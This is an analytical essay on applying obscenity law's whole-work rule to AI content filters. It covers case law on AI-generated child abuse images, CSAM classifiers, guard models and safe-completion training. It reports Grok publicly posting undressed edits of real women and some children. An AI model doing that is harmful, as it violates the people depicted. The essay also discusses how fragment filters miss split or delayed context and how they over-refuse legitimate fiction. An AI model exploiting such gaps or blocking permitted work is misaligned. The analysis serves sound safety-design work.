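In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer-generated and other images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In *Cyberspace Cases Force Court to Reexamine Basic Assumptions*, Corn-Revere (2002) reads the decision as reaffirming that child pornography is illegal because its makers abuse real children. If no real child was involved, there was no longer a reason to ignore the rest of the work, and Justice Kennedy could object in the same opinion to punishing a film for a single explicit scene.

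The court rejected each of the government's other reasons for the ban. The government argued that abusers might use the images to groom children, but the court said the state cannot ban material for adults because children might see it. The government also argued that the images might encourage abuse, but it had shown only a remote connection. Its third argument was that the images sustained the market for real material. The court found that implausible, since few producers would risk prison by abusing children if computer images sold just as well. Finally, prosecutors feared that they could no longer prove which pictures were real. The court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

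The decision did not cover sexual images made by altering innocent photographs of real children. The court noted that these images affect real children and so are closer to the ones in *Ferber*. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them, for example in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and *United States v. Mecham* (2020).

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with a new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers drawings and cartoons as well as computer images, and the minor does not have to exist. One version of the offence requires the image to be obscene. The other applies to images of certain graphic acts and requires only that the image lack serious value.

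Christopher Handley, an Iowa collector of Japanese comics, challenged both versions after customs officers intercepted a parcel of books he had ordered. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial judge struck down the version without an obscenity requirement because it used only one of the three parts of the *Miller* test. He let the other version stand. Handley pleaded guilty the next year and received six months in prison, so no jury decided whether his comics, each taken as a whole, were obscene.

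The Eighth Circuit also accepts the obscenity version. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted over anime images argued that they did not show real children. The judges replied that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional.

Together, *Free Speech Coalition* and *Handley* restore the whole-work rule whenever no real child is involved. That rule may not help the maker of an AI image much. A jury could weigh one page of a comic against its plot, but a generated picture often stands alone, and then the picture is the whole work.

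### *Anderegg*

The leading American case on AI-generated images concerns Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. According to Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of the appeal opinions, prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion to produce hundreds of realistic sexual images of minors and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and also with transferring obscene material to a minor. The government conceded that the charged images did not depict a real child and that it could not link them to one.

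The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. The appeals judges relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material in one's home. The Supreme Court had made an exception for images of real children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), to protect the victims and shrink the market. The government wanted the same exception for Anderegg's images, but the appeals judges found it was repeating arguments that had failed in 2002.

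The ruling leaves in place the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. The judges treated the images as obscene for the purposes of the appeal, and did not decide how to judge a generated image within a larger work.

Judge John Lee, joined by one colleague, added that the courts would benefit from new guidance from the Supreme Court. He noted that investigators may now spend time looking for children who do not exist, and that abusers may disguise real photographs as generated ones. He also cited a report that a major dataset for training image generators contained hundreds of real abuse images. If demand for generated images creates demand for real ones to train on, making a picture of a fictional child may not be separate from the abuse of real children, though the Supreme Court assumed in 2002 that it was. Lee acknowledged that the evidence in the case was too limited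 to settle this. His argument is stronger than the government's because it rests on the same concern as *Ferber*, the abuse of real children.

### Real adults who did not agree

The harm done by intimate images of adults often depends on consent. A photograph that someone chose to post can look the same as one that a former partner posted without consent. A classifier given only the images cannot distinguish the two, and the rest of the website may not help.

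The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to further conditions. It also covers "digital forgeries", fake images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. That duty applies whether the image appears on a gossip page or in an essay about online abuse.

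Context still has some role. The criminal offence does not cover an image of an adult if what it shows is a matter of public concern. The definition of a forgery also requires people to view the image "as a whole", but to judge whether it looks authentic, not whether it has artistic value. A large label saying "fake" might take a picture outside the definition, although the woman in it might be just as distressed.

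The need for such rules became obvious at the turn of 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Britain also brought into force a new offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

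A picture of a woman in a bikini is not sexually explicit, so an ordinary filter for sexual content would let many of these pictures through. The Take It Down Act would not cover them either, because it applies to nudity and explicit sexual conduct. No threshold for explicitness could separate an edited photograph of a stranger from a swimwear advertisement. The relevant evidence was the request, in which a user supplied a photograph of a real person and asked the model to undress her. X's ban on such edits removes the need to determine consent, but it also stops people from editing pictures of themselves.

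### When an extract loses the film's protection

British law on extreme pornography shows how part of a work can become unlawful when it is taken out of the whole. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence to possess explicit, realistic pornographic images of certain violent and other acts. An image is pornographic if it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Where an image belongs to a series, a court also considers the context the series provides, so a shocking image in a serious film may not be pornographic.

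The Act exempts from the offence anyone who has a recording of a film approved by the British film classification board, whatever images it contains. An extract can lose this protection if it must reasonably be assumed that someone extracted the images solely or principally for sexual arousal, so a person may lawfully own a film but commit an offence by keeping a two-minute clip from it.

*The Confessional Unmasked* was made in much the same way, by selecting sexual passages from manuals for priests. The British rule treats an extract as a new item with its own purpose, and does not treat the original as pornography just because someone could misuse part of it.

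That distinction is useful for a filter that receives one scene from a longer story. If the writer of the farm story asks a model to tighten the auctioneer's scene, she has separated it from the story in order to improve the story. Another user might ask for the same scene with the plot removed. The filter could receive identical text in both cases, but only the first request is a reason to consider the rest of the story.

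### An age on an earlier page

Reading the whole can also count against a passage. In *Ginzburg v. United States*, the case over the magazine *Eros*, the Supreme Court gave weight to how Ralph Ginzburg had advertised his publications. He had tried to mail them from the Pennsylvania villages of Intercourse and Blue Ball. The court held that, in a close case, selling material for its sexual appeal could lead to a finding of obscenity.

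A sexual passage about a minor can seem to be about an adult when it is read out of context. Suppose a story gives a character's age, which is under 18, on page 5, and a sexual passage on page 80 mentions the character but not the age. A filter that allows scenes between adults and scores each page separately would pass page 5 because it isn't sexual, and page 80 because nothing there identifies the character as a minor.

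This is the reverse of the problem with *Ulysses*, whose passages failed when judged alone although the book passed as a whole. It also can't be detected by any formula that combines scores for sexual content, because none of those scores includes the character's age.

Adding a detector for children would not be enough. A filter that blocked any text with a sexual passage on one page and a child on another would block a family saga in which a couple have a love scene and, some chapters later, a baby. A character who is a child in chapter one may also be forty by chapter nine. A workable rule would have to be something like this:

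block if some passage is sexual, involves character *c*, and *c* is under 18 at that point in the story

To apply it, a filter has to recognise that "Anna", "she" and "the doctor" are the same person and track how much time has passed.

Applying this rule requires wide reading, but a single passage is enough to break it. The harshest reading of "taken as a whole" works the same way, which suits a ban with no exception for literary merit. OpenAI's Model Spec has such a ban on sexual content involving minors, and it covers fiction. American law is less strict about writing, because *Ferber* does not cover it and prosecutors would have to prove obscenity.

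A streaming filter that keeps the full prefix can take a character's age into account if the age comes before the sexual scene. If the age first appears on page 100, the filter may already have released a scene on page 80 that showed no sign of a problem. The service therefore has a much stronger reason than with adult scenes to hold a doubtful passage until the ages are clear. It also needs to check the earlier conversation, because the age may be in a message from an hour before.

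### Checking one image at a time

A filter can usually judge photographs of real abuse without considering their surroundings. The simplest method is hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abusive. The result is the same whether a user uploads the image alone or in the middle of a novel. OpenAI uses hash matching on its services, together with a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn for images that nobody has identified before.

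On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that vetted organisations can use it free, and that it indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of abuse images in the United States, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier.

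In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so the abusive share would rise from 20% to about 38%, which matches OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would have less work and fewer users would be wrongly accused, but the test does not measure how many abusive images both tools miss.

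Three companies that tested the classifier early reported figures that are hard to compare, because two are shares of what it flagged and the third is a share of what it should catch. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

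The model card, the technical document that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier, gives detection rates by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images in the first group, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. They credit OpenAI with publishing the gap and note that nobody can tell whether rival tools do better, because their makers publish no such figures.

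These errors call for a better classifier because correctly classifying an abuse image is enough to decide whether to block it, which was not true of the farm story. A missed image can leave a child unprotected, and a false positive can lead to penalties beyond a lost story. Newsroom America reports that when OpenAI issues one of its new warnings in ChatGPT, it also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

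### A test for sorting categories

An operator can sort categories of content by imagining a passage in different contexts. If some genuine context would remove the harm, the harm depends on the work's meaning, and the filter should judge the whole work. If no context would remove it, the harm comes from the passage existing at all, and that passage alone is enough to justify a block.

Even when one part is enough to make content unlawful, a filter may need to read more than that part to recognise it. The operator therefore has to work out what information the filter needs.

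| | Could the surroundings excuse it? | What a filter needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex scene between adults in a novel** | Yes, unless the policy bans all such scenes | The scene and the rest of the story |
| **Sexual image of a real child** | No | Usually the image alone |
| **Intimate image of a real adult without consent** | Rarely | The image, who is in it and whether they agreed |
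| **Sexual passage about a child character** | Under American law, possibly; under OpenAI's policy, no | The passage and everything that bears on the character's age |
| **Extract from an approved film, under the British rule** | Yes, while the image stays in the film | The extract and the apparent reason for making it |

Fictional child characters are the hardest case for the test. Writing a story involves no real child, so the argument in *Ferber* does not apply. A company that bans all sexual passages about child characters has to claim that they do harm wherever they appear, perhaps because abusers could use them in grooming. The Supreme Court thought that argument too weak to justify a criminal ban on images made without children. A company can reasonably act on weaker evidence in deciding what its own model will write, because its refusal carries no criminal penalty. But a serious novel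 about abuse may need a passage that makes the abuse clear, and a rule that ignores the novel's purpose will sometimes block it.

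## Does the legal principle carry over to filters?

No story could excuse a photograph of a child's abuse, but a story may justify an explicit scene between adults. For scenes of that kind, the argument for applying the whole-work rule to filters has five premises:

1. The meaning of a sexual passage depends on its context.
2. A filter that judges the passage alone will block work worth having.
3. Generated text has a whole, as a novel does.
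4. The filter can take that whole into account.
5. A wrongful block matters enough to justify the cost of avoiding it.

If all five hold, a filter should judge the auctioneer's scene as part of the farm story. American law is unlikely to force companies to accept that conclusion, so they would have to be persuaded of it on its merits. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that courts now treat moderation as a company's own editorial judgement, so they would probably strike down a statute telling companies how to moderate.

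### Context and value

The evidence that context changes meaning comes from printed works, but it applies equally to generated ones. Readers of the farm story learn the purpose of the night from the auctioneer's notebook, whether a person or a model wrote that paragraph.

The first premise does not apply to a company that forbids every explicit scene. But OpenAI's Model Spec allows erotica in artistic contexts, and a scene read alone may not show whether its context is artistic.

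Someone who accepts that context matters could still doubt that the blocked stories are a loss. The writer Ted Chiang has argued that art requires choices at every scale and that a prompt contains very few. On that view, a blocked story is no more of a loss than a rough draft, since the model can replace it in two minutes.

Chiang's argument comes up in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), the best public evidence of how people use chatbots for fiction. The study analysed 573,453 English-language conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to the publication of their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A language model read the opening exchanges of each conversation and classified 34% of the conversations as requests for fiction, including role-play and erotica.

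That 34% share depends heavily on a few people. The top 2% of fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user reduces the share to 7.1%. The users were probably also unusual, because the chatbots required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits on explicit content.

A classifier labelled 27% of the fiction conversations as sexually explicit, which is probably an underestimate. In a sample of 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, the classifier found only 69% of the explicit ones, and 84% of its explicit labels were right. If those rates hold throughout, the true share is about a third, but the rates are uncertain because the sample would have contained only a few dozen explicit conversations.

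The demand for explicit fiction is clear, but the figure does not measure how much good work a filter would block. It counts requests, whether the user asked for a story that is pornographic from start to finish or a family saga with one love scene. It probably would not count the farm story, because its writer asked for no sex.

The same data weaken Chiang's objection a little. The median opening prompt for fiction was 103 words long. One user wrote a 182-word prompt for a time-travel story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who wants to end her parents' forced marriage, and received 679 words. The prose was full of clichés, but Gupta and colleagues think this was more or less what the user wanted. Mei points out that free-speech law also recognises the interests of listeners, so a story can be worth protecting for its reader's sake even if a machine wrote it. Filters also block scenes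 for some novelists who have made thousands of choices themselves and want help with one chapter.

The second premise is therefore true of some explicit fiction, though nobody has measured how much. The whole-work rule does not have to protect the rest, as Samuel Roth's loss under it shows.

### The whole of a generated text

A printed novel comes with covers. For generated text, there are at least four candidates for the whole:

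| | What it includes for the farm story | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer** | The text that the model sent in one message | Sending the story in instalments can change the verdict |
| **The conversation** | The story, the request and any revisions | It may contain several unrelated texts |
| **The user's project** | Everything else the writer has drafted | The filter has only what she pastes in |
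| **The book** | The collection or novel that will contain the story | It may never exist |

The choice greatly changes the proportion of text that is explicit. The average reply in the conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied was 385 words long. The auctioneer's 150 explicit words would be 39% of such a reply. They are 3% of the farm story, and would be 0.75% of an average piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, which is about 20,000 words long. Newer models can write much longer answers, but where an answer ends still depends more on the service and the prompt than on the plot.

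Some of a model's answers are plainly not whole works. One user repeatedly submitted dialogue that broke off in the middle of a character's sentence, so each reply began with the rest of the sentence.

The conversation isn't a reliable unit either. The user who wanted the Meredith Lexington story asked for it in more than 30 similar conversations, changing small details such as whether a scarf she buys at the market is magical. Gupta and colleagues describe "story cyclers", who work on one story for a while and then switch to another, and "infinite story demanders", who ask for nearly the same story for months. The most prolific user in the data started one story thousands of times. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of the opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. For the ten heaviest users, the figure was 85%.

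Thirty versions of a story could count as one work or thirty. In *Kois*, the pictures belonged with the article because they helped readers understand it. The versions of the Meredith Lexington story are alternatives, and readers don't need one to understand another. Each is therefore a whole by itself, and 29 tame versions should not offset an explicit one. But if the farm story's writer asks the model to revise only the auctioneer's scene, the new scene replaces the old one, and the natural whole is the story with the new scene in it.

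In general, a filter would do best to treat the story as the whole, however many messages it takes up, and the conversation as evidence about the story. The US government argued similarly about websites, saying that a court should judge a column in the context of its site but restrict only the column. A filter could likewise judge a scene in the context of the whole conversation and withhold only that scene. Chapters the writer has pasted in should count for much more than a book she only says she will write.

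The conversation can also count against a scene. A user might receive the farm story and then ask for the night scene again and again, each time with less about the farm and more about the sex. By the twentieth request, the two sisters are only an excuse, and a filter that still counted the original plot in the scene's favor would be judging the earlier story instead of what the user is now requesting.

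Anyone can also ask for an explicit scene and nothing else. The scene is then the whole work, so the whole-work rule leads to the same verdict as the isolated-passage rule. That is the right result, since no novel surrounds the scene, but it limits what the rule can achieve. Learned Hand worried about readers who would turn straight to two pages of *Hagar Revelly*, and such readers can now ask a chatbot for pages like those without the novel.

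### A theme without an author

A dominant theme seems to require an author with something to say. The writer of the farm story asked for two sisters and an auction, and the model added the night scene by predicting tokens, so perhaps nobody had a purpose for it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that, in the fan fiction they studied, users may care mainly about large choices, such as the characters and their relationships, and be happy to leave the execution to the model.

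Courts, however, look for the theme in the work. Mei notes that the test for prurient interest concerns the dominant character of the work, not its creator's private intent. A reader can see that the stolen figure explains the unfair auction without knowing whether anyone planned it. (Mei then argues that many AI-generated sexual images pass the test because people make them out of curiosity or as parody, which seems to rely on the intent that the test excludes.)

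This reply works if a judge considers the dominant theme or asks what a scene does in the story. It works less well under the Canadian test, which requires sexual material to be essential to a wider artistic purpose, because if nobody requested the scene, it's possible that nobody had such a purpose for it.

A more damaging objection is that generated scenes are easy to replace. In the *Oz* case, Lord Widgery thought a novelist was entitled to have a novel judged as a whole because cutting one passage might destroy its theme. A language model can rewrite a scene in seconds so that the sister lets the lowest bid slip over dinner, and the plot survives. Losing a generated scene therefore matters less than losing a page of *Ulysses*. But this is mainly an argument about what to do after a text has been judged unacceptable. If 150 words can be replaced so easily, an operator has little excuse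 for withholding the other 4,850.

### Having the text and understanding it

The fourth premise, that a filter can take the whole into account, assumes that the filter can see the whole story and can recognise what a scene contributes to it. The filter can see the whole story only if the service waits until the model has finished writing it. Published tests of guard models have not established that a filter can recognise what a scene contributes.

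Human judges have often disagreed about what is obscene. *Imagine a Community* (Albert, 2023), a history of obscenity law and its influence on online platforms, cites a count of thirteen Supreme Court obscenity cases between 1957 and 1968 that produced 54 separate opinions. To be worth using, a filter that reads the whole work must make fewer or less serious mistakes than one that scores the scene alone, but it doesn't have to resolve disputes that the justices could not.

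### Comparing a refusal with a conviction

A single wrongful refusal is a far smaller wrong than a single wrongful conviction. Samuel Roth received a five-year prison sentence, while the writer of the farm story loses a few minutes and a text that she can ask for again, write herself or get from another company. Gupta and colleagues mention services such as RedQuill that sell custom erotica and advertise their lack of filters. No state has punished the writer, and the company that refused her has its own interest in what its product writes.

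A publisher charged with obscenity can usually have a jury and can appeal a conviction, while the farm story's writer gets a code or a stock message, which may not identify the sentence at fault. The courts did not always give reasons either. According to Albert, the Supreme Court reversed obscenity convictions without writing opinions from 1967 to 1973. Florida has tried to make large social media companies explain themselves, with a law that gives them seven days to send a user a "thorough rationale" for removing a post. Mei thinks such mandates probably violate the companies' own right to free speech. If so, a blocked user will get reasons only when a company chooses to give them.

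The other difference is scale. If one jury misjudges a novel, the next jury can still do better, but a filter repeats its mistake on every similar text. If a filter had wrongly stopped 1% of the fiction conversations in Gupta and colleagues' data, it would have stopped nearly 2,000, on a service with about 10,000 users. Such errors also tend to affect the same people, as when the word list removed so many harmless pages about gay and lesbian subjects.

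Albert's history gives another reason to be cautious about borrowing from the law. When Facebook first published its rules for users, it called them "community standards", a phrase that comes from *Roth*. Albert objects that no community was in charge in either obscenity law or moderation. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not tell jurors which geographical community they spoke for or hear experts on its standards. Albert argues that in both fields the word "community" provided cover for unpredictable and unaccountable decisions.

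Payment companies now set much of the standard for sexual material online. Albert describes lists of forbidden words and acts that they have imposed on pornography sites, including a ban on scenes involving hypnosis. One Mastercard rule forbids selling an image that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". Most of those words echo *Miller*, but the rule as Albert quotes it doesn't mention community standards or require the work to be judged as a whole. Albert concludes that the result is a uniform standard without analysis of individual works, a jury or published decisions.

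An AI company could borrow the whole-work rule in the same way. It could announce that it judges every story as a whole, but run a classifier on 150-word windows and never publish an error rate. Users would then feel reassured, but the classifier's decisions would stay the same. To avoid this, a company would have to state what it treats as the whole and test its filter on stories like the one about the farm.

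Albert also criticises obscenity law itself. The definition of "prurient" depends on an idea of healthy sex, and into the 1990s some state courts condemned material involving two men that would hardly have shocked anyone if it had involved a man and a woman. Reading the whole work doesn't fix this problem, which comes from the law's standard. A company can therefore judge whole works without adopting the law's ideas about normal sex.

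The fifth premise is therefore only partly true. Wrongly refusing one love scene does little harm, but the harm grows when a filter refuses the same kinds of writing many times. This cumulative harm is enough to justify a moderately burdensome remedy, if the remedy works.

### The case for judging fragments

Young users are the best reason to judge a scene by itself. A fourteen-year-old who reads the auctioneer's scene is exposed to it whatever the rest of the story is about, and may well skip the rest. A company also cannot be sure who is reading. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI is giving the restricted version to every user it can detect is under 18, so minors who go undetected don't get that version.

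A separate version may not be enough even for the teenagers who use it. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media tested the product and found it failed in five key areas. This finding is about the product overall, not its sexual-content filter in particular.

These facts support a strict rule for accounts that probably belong to teenagers. They would support the same rule for everyone only if age detection were too poor for a company to treat adults differently. The Supreme Court rejected a similar restriction in *Butler v. Michigan*, when it refused to let a state keep books from adults to protect the young.

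Concern for minors also helped to end OpenAI's plan for an erotic mode. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the *Financial Times* on that concern and on the worry that sexual chatbots could encourage unhealthy attachments. Judging messages one at a time does little to prevent attachment, which can grow over months of affectionate conversation without one explicit message. Detecting it would require reading more than the latest answer.

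Speed is a more general advantage of judging by the passage. A small classifier can check a passage almost instantly, while a model that reasons about 5,000 words takes longer and costs more.

Fragments are also easier to judge consistently. Ideally, the same scene gets the same verdict wherever it appears, so an operator can test the rule and users can learn it. The 54 opinions suggest that readers of whole works quickly start to disagree. But the payment companies' word lists are also consistent, partly because they treat very different works alike.

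People can also invent context to justify content they want for other reasons, but this does not work on a filter that ignores context.

These are all good reasons to use fragment scores to find scenes that need attention. For adult users, they are weaker reasons to base the final decision on those scores, because a slower check can follow the quick one.

### Letting a fragment trigger a review

OpenAI already combines a quick check with a slow one for biology and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small classifiers first flag content that might be relevant. The company sets them to miss very little, so they also flag much that is harmless. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the flagged content. OpenAI doesn't describe using this arrangement for erotica, but an operator could use it for fiction.

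Suppose 100 of 1,000 stories contain an explicit scene, and the operator's policy, read in context, forbids 20 of those 100 and allows the other 80. The fragment classifier flags all 100, plus 20 stories without an explicit scene. The slow model then reads all 120 flagged stories in full and correctly judges 90% of the forbidden ones and 90% of the acceptable ones.

| | Fragment score decides | Fragment score triggers a review |
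|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden stories blocked** | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| **Acceptable stories blocked** | 100 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| **Stories the slow model reads** | 0 | 120 |

The review prevents 90 wrongful blocks and lets two forbidden stories through. In general, if the first stage flags a share *R*₁ of the forbidden stories and the second blocks a share *R*₂ of those, the system catches

*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂

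The same formula, with different rates, gives the share of acceptable stories that the filter blocks. Since neither factor can exceed 1, adding a review can reduce both kinds of block but never increase either. Missing two stories to save 90 seems worthwhile for sex between adults, but it would not be for instructions that could get somebody killed.

The 90% figure is invented, and the outcome depends on it. If the slow model were right only 60% of the time, it would still cut wrongful blocks from 100 to 40, but it would release 8 of the 20 forbidden stories.

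The design also has no effect on a story that never triggers a review. The long story that is suggestive throughout but never explicit would pass a first stage with a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would send it for review, along with many innocent romances.

Reviews take computing power as well as time. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. Reviewing love scenes alone would presumably need less, because that figure covers every kind of harm and OpenAI says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relaxes them later. To save time, the company sometimes runs the slow model in the background while the user is already reading, so the verdict may come late, as in Microsoft's asynchronous mode.

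### Guards that read a written policy

The second stage needs a guard model that can apply a rule about context. An ordinary classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone can download. They take a written policy and either a single message or a full conversation, and return a decision with their reasoning.

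An operator who wanted the whole-work rule could therefore write a policy that allows an explicit scene between adults if the story depends on it, and that treats the full story as the work even if it runs over several messages. The operator could revise the wording the next day without collecting new examples.

How well the models would follow such a rule is a separate question. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner and with GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model. In the main test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label for every policy. The other two tests used older public datasets.

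| | Every policy right | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model** | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model** | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| **Safety Reasoner** | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| **GPT-5 Thinking** | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |

The percentages in the first column understate how often a model is right about a single policy, because the test requires several correct answers at once. With a hypothetical five policies per test item and independent errors, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time.

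None of the three tests was designed to measure whether a model can tell that a plot depends on a sex scene. The earlier experiment that hid harmful passages in long texts is somewhat encouraging, because OpenAI's guard lost much less accuracy than most of the other models. This shows that it can still find a passage in a long text, which is necessary but not sufficient for judging the passage in context.

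OpenAI says the gpt-oss-safeguard models are too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform, which is a reason to use them only after a fragment has been flagged. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. An operator who has settled on a policy and can afford to label enough examples might therefore do better to train a classifier on whole stories.

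The model's written reasoning may not answer the complaint that filters give no reasons, because OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. A service that showed this reasoning to a blocked novelist might be giving her a false explanation. The reasoning would be more useful to a human reviewer who could compare it with the story.

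### Training the model that writes

An operator can also change the model that writes the story, so that fewer scenes need blocking. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why this was fragile. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical data about setting off fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded one and refused the blunter one, although the answers would have been equally dangerous.

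Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the output. During training, one grader gives the answer a safety score *s* from 0 to 1, which falls with the severity of any violation. Another gives it a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose the policy forbids the auctioneer's scene, and the graders give these scores to three possible answers:

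| | *s* | *h* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Story with the explicit scene** | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| **Story that stops at the bedroom door** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| **Refusal with an offer of other help** | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Training would push the model towards the second answer, which keeps nearly all of the story. If the policy allowed the scene because the plot needs it, the first answer would have *s* = 1 and a reward of 1, and the model would learn to write the scene. The formula works with either policy. Which answer training favours depends on whether the safety grader reads the scene in context, so the question of whether to judge the passage or the whole now applies to the grader instead of the filter.

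The results are good for the harms that Yuan and colleagues mainly studied. They tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The fairest comparison is between two small models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts connected with illegal behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of answers from the model with the new training as safe, compared with 87% for the other. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of the pairs and the other model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. Its share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. It did slightly worse on one automatic test of malicious requests about illegal activity.

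The evidence about sexual writing is thinner. Only about 850 of the 9,000 prompts (9.41%) were in the erotic category, which the researchers define as "harmful sexual content", and the human reviewers saw none of them. For erotic prompts with malicious intent, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training. The automatic safety grader marked an answer unsafe if it detected any violation. Whether one passage could therefore make a whole story unsafe depends on what counts as a violation under OpenAI's unpublished category rules.

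The method needs no second model while the user waits, but its mistakes can be harder to notice. When a filter blocks the farm story, the writer can see that it was blocked. A model that has learned to cut away before a sex scene may do so even where the policy would have allowed the scene. A writer who never asked for the scene will not know that it was left out, so user complaints can't show how often this happens.

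*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe answers that are more useful than bare refusals. Its own method adds an explanation and suggested alternatives to refusals, without changing which requests the model refuses. A novelist would get a reason and something to try next, but still couldn't appeal.

These designs can also conflict, because an output classifier that judges fragments will block scenes that training allowed. The simplest precaution is to write one policy that defines the whole, train the model on it, and give the same policy to the guard that reviews flagged stories.
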